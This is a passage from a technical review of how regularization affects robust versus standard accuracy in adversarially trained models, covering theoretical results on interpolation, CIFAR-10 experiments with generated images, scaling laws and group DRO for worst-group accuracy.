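Here ξᵢ is the noise in training example i, δ is the largest gap between the model's output and the training value on any example, and the subscript + replaces negative numbers with zero. The attacker moves the input to the noisiest training example within reach. If δ is large enough, growing roughly as the square root of log n for n examples, the extra term is negligible. Leaving a gap of that size is a form of regularization.

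In one simulation, Peng and Yang fitted 80 noisy examples of the function x³ − x. The table gives the median squared error over 100 runs:

| Method | No attack | Attack with r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial regression | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same curve, moved to within 0.3 of each training value | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial regression that interpolates | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Minimum-norm two-layer network | 0.823 | 2.639 |

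The first two methods have the same standard risk, but the second has three times the robust risk. The second method is artificial, however, because it changes the fitted curve only at the training points. The interpolating version of local polynomial regression is more natural. Its standard accuracy is slightly worse, and it does about five times worse under attack. The network overfits harmfully even without an attack.

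Peng and Yang conclude that no network that nearly interpolates noisy data can be optimally robust. This conclusion is weaker for images, because their robust risk stops converging only once r exceeds roughly n^(−1/d), the radius at which an attacker can usually reach a training example. For 50,000 images (n) with 3,072 values each (d), that radius is 0.996, almost the full range of every pixel value, while the usual attack limit is 0.03. Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, so the true threshold must be lower, but the theorem doesn't determine it. Peng and Yang also note that a higher dimension can protect an interpolator by spreading out the training points.

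### When overfitting is harmless under attack

Interpolating noisy labels does not always ruin robustness. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* that an adversarially trained two-layer network can fit every attacked training example, including the mislabelled ones, and still reach nearly the best possible robust error.

Their inputs form two clusters centred at μ and −μ, one for each class. If p is the share of wrong labels, n the number of examples, d the number of features and ε the ℓ2 limit of the attack, then

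robust error ≤ p + 2 exp( −c‖μ‖² ( (‖μ‖/C)√(n/d) − ε/‖μ‖ )² )

where c and C are constants. No classifier can do much better than p, because test labels are wrong at the same rate. When the second term is small, regularization has almost nothing left to improve.

The result assumes that the number of features is much larger than both n² and n‖μ‖², that few labels are wrong, and that the network starts from very small weights and learns slowly. The attack must also be small relative to the signal, with ε/‖μ‖ at most (‖μ‖/C)√(n/d). In simulations with 100 examples, around 1,000 features and 10% wrong labels, the robust training loss went to zero and the robust test error settled near 10%. This error was higher with stronger attacks, weaker signals or more features.

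This is compatible with the theorem about mislabelled clusters because inputs lie far apart in high dimensions. Two inputs with 1,000 independent features of variance 1 are typically about 45 apart. In a simulation with ‖μ‖ = 5 and ε/‖μ‖ = 0.1, the attacker can move an input by only 0.5, which is far too little to reach a mislabelled training example.

Wang and colleagues also see no conflict between their theorem and robust overfitting in practice, because the theorem covers only small attacks on one kind of data, and experiments with small attacks find little robust overfitting. They leave open what happens under moderate attacks, where the image experiments show the largest effects.

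Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) later studied a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how much attention to give each one. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* proves that this network can reach nearly zero robust training loss and very low robust test error if the signal is strong enough and the attack is weaker than the signal. When the attack is fairly strong, the attention weights barely change during training and the network behaves like a linear model. The theorem assumes that the training data contain no wrong labels, so it doesn't show that the network can memorize errors harmlessly.

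### Regression without noise

If noise were the whole explanation, regularization would have nothing to offer on clean data. Donhauser and colleagues show that it can still lower robust risk. They study ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ ( yᵢ − w·xᵢ )² + λ‖w‖²

The d features are independent with variance 1, and each target value is exactly w\*·xᵢ, where the true weights w\* have length 1. As λ approaches zero, the solution converges to the minimum-norm interpolator.

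The attacker may add any δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε and w\*·δ = 0. The second condition makes the perturbation consistent, meaning that it leaves the true answer unchanged. Such perturbations do not change the output of a model whose weights point exactly along w\*, even if the norm of the weights is too small.

It therefore helps to split the error in the weights into two parts. Let a be the error along the true direction, which is 1 − w·w\*, and let b be the length of the part of w that lies across it. The standard risk is a² + b². An attacker can't exploit a, but can increase the size of every prediction error by εb. Averaging the squared result over the normally distributed inputs gives

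robust risk = a² + (1 + ε²)b² + 2ε√(2/π) × b√(a² + b²)

The attack adds two terms to the risk, and both are zero when b is zero. Robust risk therefore gives more weight than standard risk to error perpendicular to the true direction.

Even when the data have no noise, b is nonzero because there are fewer examples than features. The training data then determine w\* only in the directions that the training inputs span, and the interpolator is the projection of w\* onto those directions. If there are twice as many features as examples, the projection keeps half of the squared length of w\* and points at an angle to w\*, so a² and b² are both 0.25.

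Theorem 3.1 gives the limits of both errors as n and d grow with a fixed ratio γ = d/n:

a = λm(−λ)  and  a² + b² = λ²m′(−λ)

with m(z) = ( 1 − γ − z − √( (1 − γ − z)² − 4γz ) ) / ( 2γz ). Noise of variance σ² would add σ²γ( m(−λ) − λm′(−λ) ) to b². In simulations with 1,000 examples, the risks closely matched these limits.

Donhauser and colleagues trained their regression models on unperturbed inputs because ordinary adversarial training already regularizes them. With an ℓ2 attack that need not be consistent, the training loss contains the ridge penalty ε²‖w‖² and another term that also grows with ‖w‖, so the trained model cannot interpolate.

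### How large is the effect?

For each ratio of features to examples, the following table compares the interpolator with a regularized estimator whose penalty is close to the best for robust risk. The figures are calculated from Theorem 3.1 with ε = 0.4, the value Donhauser and colleagues use, and are rounded.

| d/n | λ | a² | b² | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.766 |
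| 2 | 0.2 | 0.330 | 0.188 | 0.517 | 0.746 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.562 | 0.188 | 0.750 | 1.019 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.766 | 0.051 | 0.817 | 0.955 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.766 | 0.109 | 0.875 | 1.090 |
| 8 | 60 | 0.971 | 0.002 | 0.973 | 0.999 |

At d/n = 2, the penalty lowers robust risk by 0.020 and raises standard risk by 0.017. At the higher ratios, robust risk falls by more, but standard risk rises by slightly more than robust risk falls. Regularization helps only robust risk here, as the theory predicts, but the rise in standard risk is not negligible, since it is about as large as the fall in robust risk.

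A model that always outputs zero has a risk of 1.0, with or without an attack. In the last two rows, the interpolator does worse than that under attack, and the best penalty does better by barely more than 0.001. The penalty shrinks the weights until only about 1.5% of w\* remains, so the model is robust because it hardly responds to its input. The theorem proves that interpolation can hurt robustness without noise, but at this ratio the best penalty produces a model that is close to always outputting zero.

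A weaker penalty gives a better trade-off. At d/n = 2, a penalty of 0.02 lowers robust risk by 0.005 and raises standard risk by only 0.0004. The penalty raises a² from 0.250 to 0.260 and lowers b² from 0.250 to 0.241, so standard risk, which is a² + b², barely changes. Robust risk falls because it gives more weight to b². As the penalty grows, each further reduction in b² comes with a larger increase in a².

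Donhauser and colleagues give a slightly different explanation, that the error across the true direction falls faster than the error along it rises. That holds for the lengths a and b when d/n is large. At d/n = 8, for instance, a penalty of 1.6 raises a from 0.875 to 0.898 and lowers b from 0.331 to 0.271. But the risks depend on the squares, and a² rises by 0.040 while b² falls by 0.036. The penalty is worthwhile because the attack puts extra weight on b.

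The model fits the claim better when the data are noisy. With d/n = 8 and noise of variance 0.2, as in Donhauser and colleagues' noisy simulations, the best penalty for standard risk is 1.6. It lowers standard risk by less than 1%, from 0.904 to 0.898, and robust risk by about 5%, from 1.151 to 1.096. Even with this penalty, the model has higher robust risk than one that always outputs zero.

When Hao and Zhang say that interpolators are always robust without noise, they mean that the weights can't become longer than w\*, so the robust risk can't grow without limit. This doesn't contradict the argument above, because Donhauser and colleagues show that the robust risk can still be higher than necessary. Hao and Zhang describe the effect in that work as mild, and the calculation supports this.

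### Classification and the smallest margin

A linear classifier can interpolate even under adversarial training, because it only has to predict the right sign for each attacked example. Donhauser and colleagues trained logistic regression against ℓ∞ attacks of size up to 0.1, using 1,000 examples and 8,000 features. The true label was the sign of the first feature, and the other 7,999 were irrelevant. Both a ridge penalty and early stopping gave substantially lower robust risk than training to convergence. They also lowered standard risk, so this experiment supports the claim that regularization lowers robust risk, but not the claim that it leaves standard risk unchanged.

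The penalty changes which margins training improves. With a very weak penalty, the weights grow long, and the examples with the smallest margins account for nearly all the loss. Training then approaches the classifier with the largest minimum margin after attack, relative to the length of its weights. With a strong penalty, the weights stay short and the loss is almost linear in the margin, so every example counts about equally and training maximizes the average margin after attack.

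The true classifier's margin on each example is the size of the first feature, which averages about 0.80, but its minimum margin over 1,000 examples is typically about 0.001. A classifier can raise that minimum only by using irrelevant features. In 8,000 dimensions the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the classifier can improve each example's margin separately by adding some weight in that example's direction. This spreads weight over thousands of features and increases the ℓ1 norm, which determines the damage from an ℓ∞ attack.

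Maximizing the average margin avoids this. In the limit of a very strong penalty, each irrelevant feature's weight is proportional to its average product with the label, after that average is shrunk towards zero by 0.1. If the average is smaller than 0.1 in absolute value, the weight is zero. These averages vary randomly, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so only about a dozen of the 7,999 irrelevant features keep any weight. The first feature has an average of 0.80, so it dominates.

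The result of this calculation depends heavily on the truth being sparse. If the signal were spread evenly over all 8,000 features, each average would be only about 0.009, and the threshold of 0.1 would remove the signal along with the noise. Donhauser and colleagues deliberately chose a sparse truth to suit ℓ∞ adversarial training, which favours sparse solutions.

Theorem 4.1 gives the limits of standard and robust risk, but only through an optimization problem that had to be solved numerically. Its predictions agree with simulations. The sparsity explanation is a conjecture, supported by the observation that the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm closely followed robust risk as the penalty varied.

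The training attacks could still have introduced noise, because they could push an input across the true boundary. At an attack limit of 0.1, this happens to about 8% of the examples. A repeat of the experiment ruled out this noise by using consistent attacks, which never cross the boundary. The risks were similar, and regularization gave the same benefit.

Donhauser and colleagues lowered the robust risk of the unpenalized classifier by deliberately flipping enough training labels to make an exact fit impossible. The wrong labels kept the classifier away from the maximum-margin solution, much as a penalty would. A well-chosen penalty always worked better, and they don't recommend flipping labels.

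Regularization had little benefit against ℓ2 attacks. The damage from an ℓ2 attack depends on the length of the weight vector but not its direction, so adversarial training produces almost the same classifier as ordinary training. In simulations with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, standard and robust risk were both high, and even the best ridge penalty barely reduced them.

It is hard to generalize across the linear results because the effect of a ridge penalty depends on the task and the attack. In noiseless regression, the penalty helps against ℓ2 attacks but raises standard risk. In classification, it helps against ℓ∞ attacks and lowers standard risk, but does almost nothing against ℓ2 attacks. Rice and colleagues' networks, by contrast, lost robustness under both kinds of attack.

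### A small network on filtered digits

Donhauser and colleagues also looked for robust overfitting in neural networks trained on data with as little noise as possible. They trained networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units on MNIST images of the digits 1 and 3, then discarded every image that any of these networks took more than 100 epochs to fit. This should remove mislabelled images and most ambiguous ones.

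Next, they trained networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 of the remaining images, without adversarial training, and tested them with a ten-step ℓ∞ attack. The early-stopped networks were still clearly more robust than the same networks at convergence. Other studies have reduced robust overfitting by removing hard images, but the gap here suggests that hard or mislabelled images are not the only cause of robust overfitting.

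The experiment can't rule out an effect of noise, because nobody can verify that the filtered images are free of it. Donhauser and colleagues say only that the noise is arguably minimal. They plot the gain in robust accuracy but not the change in standard accuracy, so the result doesn't test whether standard accuracy improves less. It also doesn't show that the linear theory explains the network's behavior. The proofs rely on an exact formula for the worst attack, which exists for linear models but not for networks.

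### Matching the penalty to the attack

The ridge penalty isn't necessarily the right one for an ℓ∞ attack. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) compares penalties based on different norms in adversarially trained linear classifiers, with the strength of each tuned. Like Donhauser and colleagues, Vilucchio and colleagues calculate exact limits for normally distributed inputs as the numbers of examples and features grow together.

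The dual norm determines how much damage an attack does. For an ℓ∞ attack, it is the ℓ1 norm. A penalty on the dual norm therefore limits the quantity that the attacker exploits. Vilucchio and colleagues also derive a general bound on the gap between training and test error under attack. One term in the bound is proportional to ε and to the largest dual norm that the penalty allows.

Their calculations confirm that when data are scarce and ℓ∞ attacks are strong, an ℓ1 penalty gives lower robust error than an ℓ2 penalty. To find out why, they divide robust error into standard error and boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right normally but wrong under attack. The advantage comes from boundary error, which approaches zero with the ℓ1 penalty as the number of examples per feature becomes very small, but not with ℓ2 or ℓ3 penalties. This supports the idea that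 regularization can affect robust error through something other than standard error, although they compare types of penalty and not a penalty with none.

The best penalty also depends on the strength of the attack. With as many examples as features and no attack, an ℓ2 penalty is best. As the ℓ∞ limit on the attack increases, the best order of the norm moves smoothly from 2 towards 1, so a penalty between ℓ1 and ℓ2 gives the lowest robust error for moderate attacks.

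The same principle holds for attacks that can change some features more than others. Vilucchio and colleagues describe such an attack with a matrix that sets how strongly the attacker is limited in each direction. A penalty based on the inverse of this matrix is heaviest in the directions where the attacker can move the input most. They find that this penalty gives the lowest robust error, and that its advantage over other penalties grows with the strength of the attack.

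## Does the benefit persist with more data, larger networks and current training methods?

Early stopping no longer helps adversarial training on CIFAR-10 once the training set includes about half a million artificial images. These images raise both robust and standard accuracy, and label smoothing then helps standard accuracy slightly more than robust accuracy. Much of the difference between regularization's effects on robust and standard accuracy therefore seems specific to small data sets that are reused hundreds of times during training. It is less clear whether the difference persists for weight decay and weight averaging, which recent training methods still use.

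### Millions of generated images

Rice and colleagues found that extra unlabelled photographs improved their best checkpoint. A diffusion model can supply extra images without new photographs. It is trained to remove noise from existing images step by step, and can then turn pure noise into new images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10. The model generates each image for a chosen class, which serves as the label.

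They trained a wide ResNet with 36 million parameters for 400 epochs, using TRADES with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. An epoch always contained 50,000 images. With up to a million generated images, 15,000 of these were original and 35,000 generated. Adding generated images therefore didn't lengthen training, but it did mean that the network saw each image less often. The second column of the table is calculated from these figures, and accuracies are in percent:

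| Generated images | Average uses of each | Standard, best | Standard, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.55 | 82.59 | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 86.15 | 85.47 | 55.71 | 48.85 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 88.20 | 87.47 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 89.71 | 89.48 | 59.91 | 59.11 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 90.76 | 90.58 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 14 | 91.13 | 90.89 | 63.35 | 63.50 |
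| 50 million | less than 1 | 91.24 | 91.15 | 64.53 | 64.51 |

Without generated images, the network lost 9.1 points of robust accuracy by the end of training, even though the recipe included weight decay, weight averaging and label smoothing. Adding 500,000 generated images eliminated this drop. The number of epochs was the same, so robust overfitting requires the network to see the same images many times, and long training alone can't explain it.

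The "best" standard accuracy is the highest at any epoch, so choosing checkpoints for robustness doesn't bias this comparison. Standard accuracy fell by 2.0 points without generated images and by about 0.2 points with 500,000 of them. The contrast was therefore clear on the small data set, but on the large one there was almost no difference left to compare.

With more data, the network also fitted its training set less closely. Without generated images, its training loss approached zero, and robust accuracy ended nearly 60 points higher on training images than on test images. As the generated set grew, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network was too small to make use of all the data. If so, it was no longer overparameterized, and the original claim doesn't apply to it.

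With 20 million generated images, increasing training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final robust accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3% and standard accuracy from 91.5% to 92.5%. The best and final checkpoints never differed by more than 0.3 points under AutoAttack. Without generated images, doubling the training time to 800 epochs lowered even the best checkpoint's robust accuracy, from 54.6% to 53.1%.

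These checkpoint comparisons cover only CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* showed in 2025 that robust overfitting still occurs when networks are trained on the original images alone.

### Generated images as a regularizer

Generated images can count as regularization because they change the training data and make the original images harder to memorize. Wang and colleagues describe them as a form of learned data augmentation. On this view, adversarial training still needs regularization, but generated images have replaced early stopping as a stronger form of it.

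This regularizer also improves standard accuracy. Between the best checkpoints in the table, adding 50 million generated images raises robust accuracy by 10.2 points and standard accuracy by 6.7 points. This cuts robust error by 22% and standard error by 43%.

Image quality also matters. With five denoising steps, the diffusion model produced poor images, and a network trained with a million of them reached 88.9% standard and 57.8% robust accuracy. Using twenty steps improved the images and raised standard accuracy by 2.2 points, to 91.1%, and robust accuracy by 5.6 points, to 63.4%.

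On Tiny-ImageNet, the benefit depended on the diffusion model's training data. A million images from a model trained only on Tiny-ImageNet raised standard accuracy by 2.1 points and robust accuracy by 1.8, compared with an earlier network trained without generated images. Images from a model trained on the full ImageNet raised them by 13.6 and 9.7 points. The second result is closer to adding new photographs than to regularization, since ImageNet contains many images that Tiny-ImageNet leaves out. Standard accuracy rose more than robust accuracy in both cases, although the earlier network came from another study with a different training recipe.

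### Other regularizers combined with generated images

Wang and colleagues also changed parts of the training method while using a million generated images. The table shows the effect in percentage points. AutoAugment applies combinations of image transformations such as rotation and recolouring, and β is the strength of the TRADES penalty on changes in the network's output under attack.

| Change | Standard | AutoAttack |
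|---|---|---|
| Add label smoothing, α = 0.1 | +0.72 | +0.52 |
| Replace crops and flips with cutout | +0.13 | −0.05 |
| Replace crops and flips with CutMix | −0.04 | −0.54 |
| Replace crops and flips with AutoAugment | +0.11 | −0.49 |
| Raise β from 2 to 5 | −1.34 | +1.03 |
| Raise β from 5 to 8 | −0.87 | −0.16 |

Over five runs of the basic recipe, the standard deviation was 0.15 points for standard accuracy and 0.12 for robust accuracy, so the effect of label smoothing is probably real. But the effect no longer shows the contrast that Pang and colleagues found on the original images, where smoothing barely changed standard accuracy.

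CutMix raised a similar network's robust accuracy in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments without generated images, but here it lowers robust accuracy slightly. Generated images may already provide the variety that CutMix would add. Wang and colleagues suspect that implementation details also matter, because another group reported that CutMix works well with generated images. Wang and colleagues did not train a network without augmentation, so the table doesn't show whether crops and flips still help.

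Only the TRADES penalty still improves robust accuracy while lowering standard accuracy, and only up to β = 5. Above that, standard accuracy falls without any gain in robustness.

The effect of batch size is a weaker hint that large data sets need less regularization. Smaller batches make the gradients noisier, which can act as an implicit regularizer. Pang and colleagues had found that batches of 128 images worked best on CIFAR-10, but with 5 million generated images, increasing the batch size from 128 to 2,048 raised robust accuracy from 63.9% to 65.5% and standard accuracy from 91.1% to 92.0%. The learning rate stayed the same, though, so the gain may have come from the larger batches suiting that rate better.

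### Scaling laws for robust accuracy

If generated images remove robust overfitting, can more images and larger networks solve the rest of the problem? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. With rare exceptions, the networks saw each image only once. The researchers then fitted the test loss with a formula of the form

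loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data set grows. E is the loss that remains however large both become. B and E depend on the quality of the generated images.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern AI chips. For a given amount of computing power, the best results come from enlarging the network and the data set at about the same rate.

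By this standard, Wang and colleagues' most robust network, with 267 million parameters, was too large. It reached 70.7% robust and 93.3% standard accuracy. With the same computing budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter network on more images and reached 71.6% robust and 93.1% standard accuracy. Their best network used a larger budget and 500 million images, and reached 73.7% and 93.7%.

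The loss in the formula combines performance on original and attacked images, so the scaling law doesn't show how the two would change separately. The law also provides little evidence about early stopping, because a network that sees each image once can't memorize it through repetition. One network trained this way, entirely on generated images, reached 71.7% robust accuracy. The best network, however, saw each CIFAR-10 image about 1,250 times, because one in eight of its training images came from that dataset.

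Some of the remaining robust error may be impossible to remove. AutoAttack fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions, and the researchers judged 727 of them invalid because the original label no longer seemed to fit. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5%.

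The study was small and its participants were not independent, but it gives some support to the idea that attacks can make training labels wrong, which *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* proposed as a cause of robust overfitting. In preliminary results, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks during training also produce invalid images. This may happen less often early in training, because attacks on a robust network are more likely to fool people than attacks on a fragile one.

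### Leading networks and their recipes

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 network under ℓ∞ attacks was Amini and colleagues' MeanSparse, with 75.3% robust and 93.6% standard accuracy. It is a wide ResNet with the same depth and width as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network and nearly the same standard accuracy, but its robust accuracy is 1.6 points higher. None of the 98 models in this category dates from after 2024, so the leading methods are already a few years old.

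ImageNet networks are much further from solving the problem, even with a smaller attack limit of 4/255. The 30 models on the ImageNet leaderboard average 73.1% standard and 46.7% robust accuracy. The ten most robust models average 77.9% standard accuracy.

Adversarial training still reduces standard accuracy. When Bunzel matched each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. Many of the CIFAR-10 matches are approximate, but the exact matches alone show a similar gap of 7.9 points.

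Recent CIFAR-10 recipes have not given up regularization. Wang and colleagues and Bartoldson and colleagues use the same settings:

| Regularizer | Setting |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.0005 |
| Weight averaging | τ = 0.995 |
| Label smoothing | α = 0.1 |
| TRADES penalty | β = 5 |

Wang and colleagues varied label smoothing and β in their sensitivity analysis but kept weight decay and weight averaging fixed. Bartoldson and colleagues adopted these settings and searched for the best learning rate and batch size. So neither set of experiments shows how much weight decay or averaging contributes when generated images are plentiful.

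These two regularizers gave some of the clearest contrasts on the original CIFAR-10 images. If they worked only by preventing memorization, they should help less with millions of images. But weight decay also affects how fast a network learns, so it could still improve robust accuracy, standard accuracy or both.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers both to predict labels and to match a diffusion model's internal representations of images. This consistently improved adversarial training across data sets, beyond what generated images achieved alone.

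### Does overparameterization itself help or harm robustness?

Two studies of ordinary training find that larger networks are more robust. In *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, Borji (2022) tried to replicate Mądry and colleagues' results on network size by training 26 small convolutional networks, with roughly 10,000 to a million parameters, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Larger networks generally did better against FGSM and 20-step PGD attacks, though the advantage eventually levelled off and some large networks were less robust than smaller ones.

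Part of this trend reflects standard accuracy. Borji's main plots show the average of standard and robust accuracy, so a network can score higher without becoming more robust. When he divided the results by each network's standard accuracy, the relationship with size weakened but did not disappear. He also trained for only 10 to 15 epochs. Many of the networks were probably too small or too briefly trained to fit their data completely, so the experiment is better evidence about size than about overparameterization.

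Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, testing ten widths of each architecture and training for up to 1,000 epochs. Wider networks were more robust to ℓ2 attacks, even where extra width barely improved standard accuracy. The trend was the same under AutoAttack as under PGD, and diagnostic checks showed no sign that the PGD attacks had failed.

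They also estimated how sharply each network's output can change with its input. For the ResNets and the fully connected networks, lower estimates were associated with higher robust accuracy, which suggests that wider networks learn smoother functions. An upper bound on the same quantity was too loose to show a useful trend.

Gupta and colleagues used weight decay at every width and kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. Even the largest networks therefore had two forms of regularization, so these results don't show that large networks can do without it. The tests also used only 1,000 images, which makes small differences between neighbouring widths unreliable.

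Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* that wider networks need stronger robust regularization in adversarial training. This is compatible with the results from ordinary training, because a wider network can be more robust than a narrow one at the same regularization strength and still gain from a stronger penalty. Rice and colleagues' width experiment is consistent with this, since even their widest network benefited from early stopping.

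Bartoldson and colleagues used β = 5 for all their networks, from 6 to 316 million parameters, so their recent scaling experiments don't show whether the penalty should grow with width. If larger networks need a higher β, the scaling law underestimates how much they could gain from their size.

### The law of robustness

In theory, robustness might need many parameters. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit change in its input. A function with a small constant is smooth, so a small attack can't change its output much. In their law of robustness, Bubeck and Sellke prove that, for certain kinds of data, fitting n noisy examples of d features each with a smooth function takes at least about nd parameters, whereas about n can be enough to fit them at all.

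CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. Borji cites a prediction of around 10 billion parameters for ImageNet. These figures are rough because the law ignores constant factors and real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values. The law also gives only a necessary condition, so training a network with enough parameters may still not find the smooth solution.

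More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect this law to the gap between robust training error and robust test error. They study regression with squared loss, where σ² is the variance of the noise, L the Lipschitz constant and ρ the ℓ2 limit of the attack. Their starting point is the inequality

robust test risk − robust training risk ≥ σ² − ( √(standard training risk) + Lρ )²

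A smooth model that fits noisy data has a low training risk even under attack, because its output changes by at most Lρ. Its test risk can't fall below σ², so there must be a gap between the two risks. If σ² is 0.25 and Lρ is 0.1, a model that fits its training data exactly has a training risk of at most 0.01 under attack, so the gap is at least 0.24.

This doesn't explain why regularization should help robust risk more than standard risk. Without an attack, Lρ is zero and the same inequality gives a gap of at least 0.25, so the guaranteed gap is slightly larger for standard risk. Without noise, the inequality doesn't guarantee any gap.

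The paper also proves that L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d) when a model fits its data with an error below the noise level. An attack doesn't change this rate if the analysis covers all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, but the bound also depends on ρ if it covers only functions with a small robust loss. For images with 3,072 values each, though, increasing n from 50,000 to 500 million raises n^(1/d) by only 0.3%.

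The number of parameters doesn't appear directly in these bounds. More and colleagues note that it enters only under further assumptions about the data, like those in Bubeck and Sellke's law. The new results therefore can't show whether larger networks need more or less regularization, and the paper includes no experiments that test this.

### Transformers, image-text models and language models

The experiments comparing robust and standard accuracy with and without a regularizer used image classifiers, mostly convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. For vision transformers, Zhang, Ding and colleagues proved a theorem about a simplified network. Kim and colleagues tested strong weight decay on language models, but only with ordinary text.

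Larger models can also be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, describe attacks that alter images to mislead CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, and then use those images against larger models that also generate text. The images often misled the larger models too. These attacks do not show whether regularization during training would have helped.

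The computation required is one obstacle to testing whether the benefit persists. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a TRADES training step with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. Measuring a regularizer's effect requires at least two such training runs, and more if researchers tune its strength. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend testing their scaling results on vision transformers with ImageNet, where the best balance between network size and data could differ.

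## Does regularization also matter more for the worst-off groups than for the average?

Regularization can also change a network's accuracy on its worst-off group far more than its average accuracy. This is a different kind of robustness, with no attacker involved. A hair-colour classifier might be right on 95% of photographs overall but on only 41% of those of blond men, because most of the blond people in its training data are women. Regularization helps such groups most when the training method already gives them extra weight. In ordinary training, it can greatly reduce accuracy on the worst-off group.

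### Group distributionally robust optimization

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in most training examples but has nothing to do with what the label means. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied three data sets that contain one:

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. Only 56 images show a waterbird on land.
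- CelebA has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, which the network sorts into blond and dark-haired. Only 1,387 show blond men.
- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences. The network decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions, and only 1,521 pairs combine such a word with an implication.

Each combination of a label and a spurious attribute, such as blond and male, forms a group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group. Average accuracy is the standard accuracy used so far, measured with the groups in the same proportions as in the training data.

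Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, so a group with 1% of the examples has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of the worst group instead:

minimize over θ ( max over groups g of the average loss on the training examples in g )

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it raises the weights of groups with a high loss, rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and updates the network using the weighted loss.

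Group DRO, which minimizes the worst group's training loss, has almost no effect once a network fits every training example. Losses are never negative, so an average loss of zero means every group's loss is zero. A network that interpolates has therefore already minimized both the average loss and the worst group's loss. If it still fails on blond men in the test set, the cause is a gap between training and test accuracy for that group, which group DRO does nothing to reduce.

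### Strong penalties and early stopping

Sagawa and colleagues tested whether regularization closes this gap. They trained a ResNet-50 on the image tasks and BERT, a language model, on MultiNLI, starting from pretrained weights. In the "usual" rows below, the networks trained to convergence with standard settings. For the strong ℓ2 penalty, the researchers raised λ from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. For early stopping, they trained for one epoch instead of 300 on Waterbirds or 50 on CelebA, and for three instead of 20 on MultiNLI. The table gives test accuracies in percent:

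| Data | Regularization | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Usual | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong ℓ2 | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Usual | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong ℓ2 | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
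| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Usual | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Sagawa and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 points while average accuracy stayed high. These gains combine the effects of regularization and group DRO. In networks trained with group DRO, regularization raised worst-group accuracy by about 46 points on CelebA, 11 on MultiNLI and 8 to 9 on Waterbirds. It lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 4.2 points.

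The gain on Waterbirds is smaller because group DRO had already reached 76.9% with the usual settings, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training. That lead doesn't fit the argument that group DRO changes nothing once a network fits its training data. A possible reason is that a network can classify every training image correctly before its loss reaches zero, so the group weights can still have some effect.

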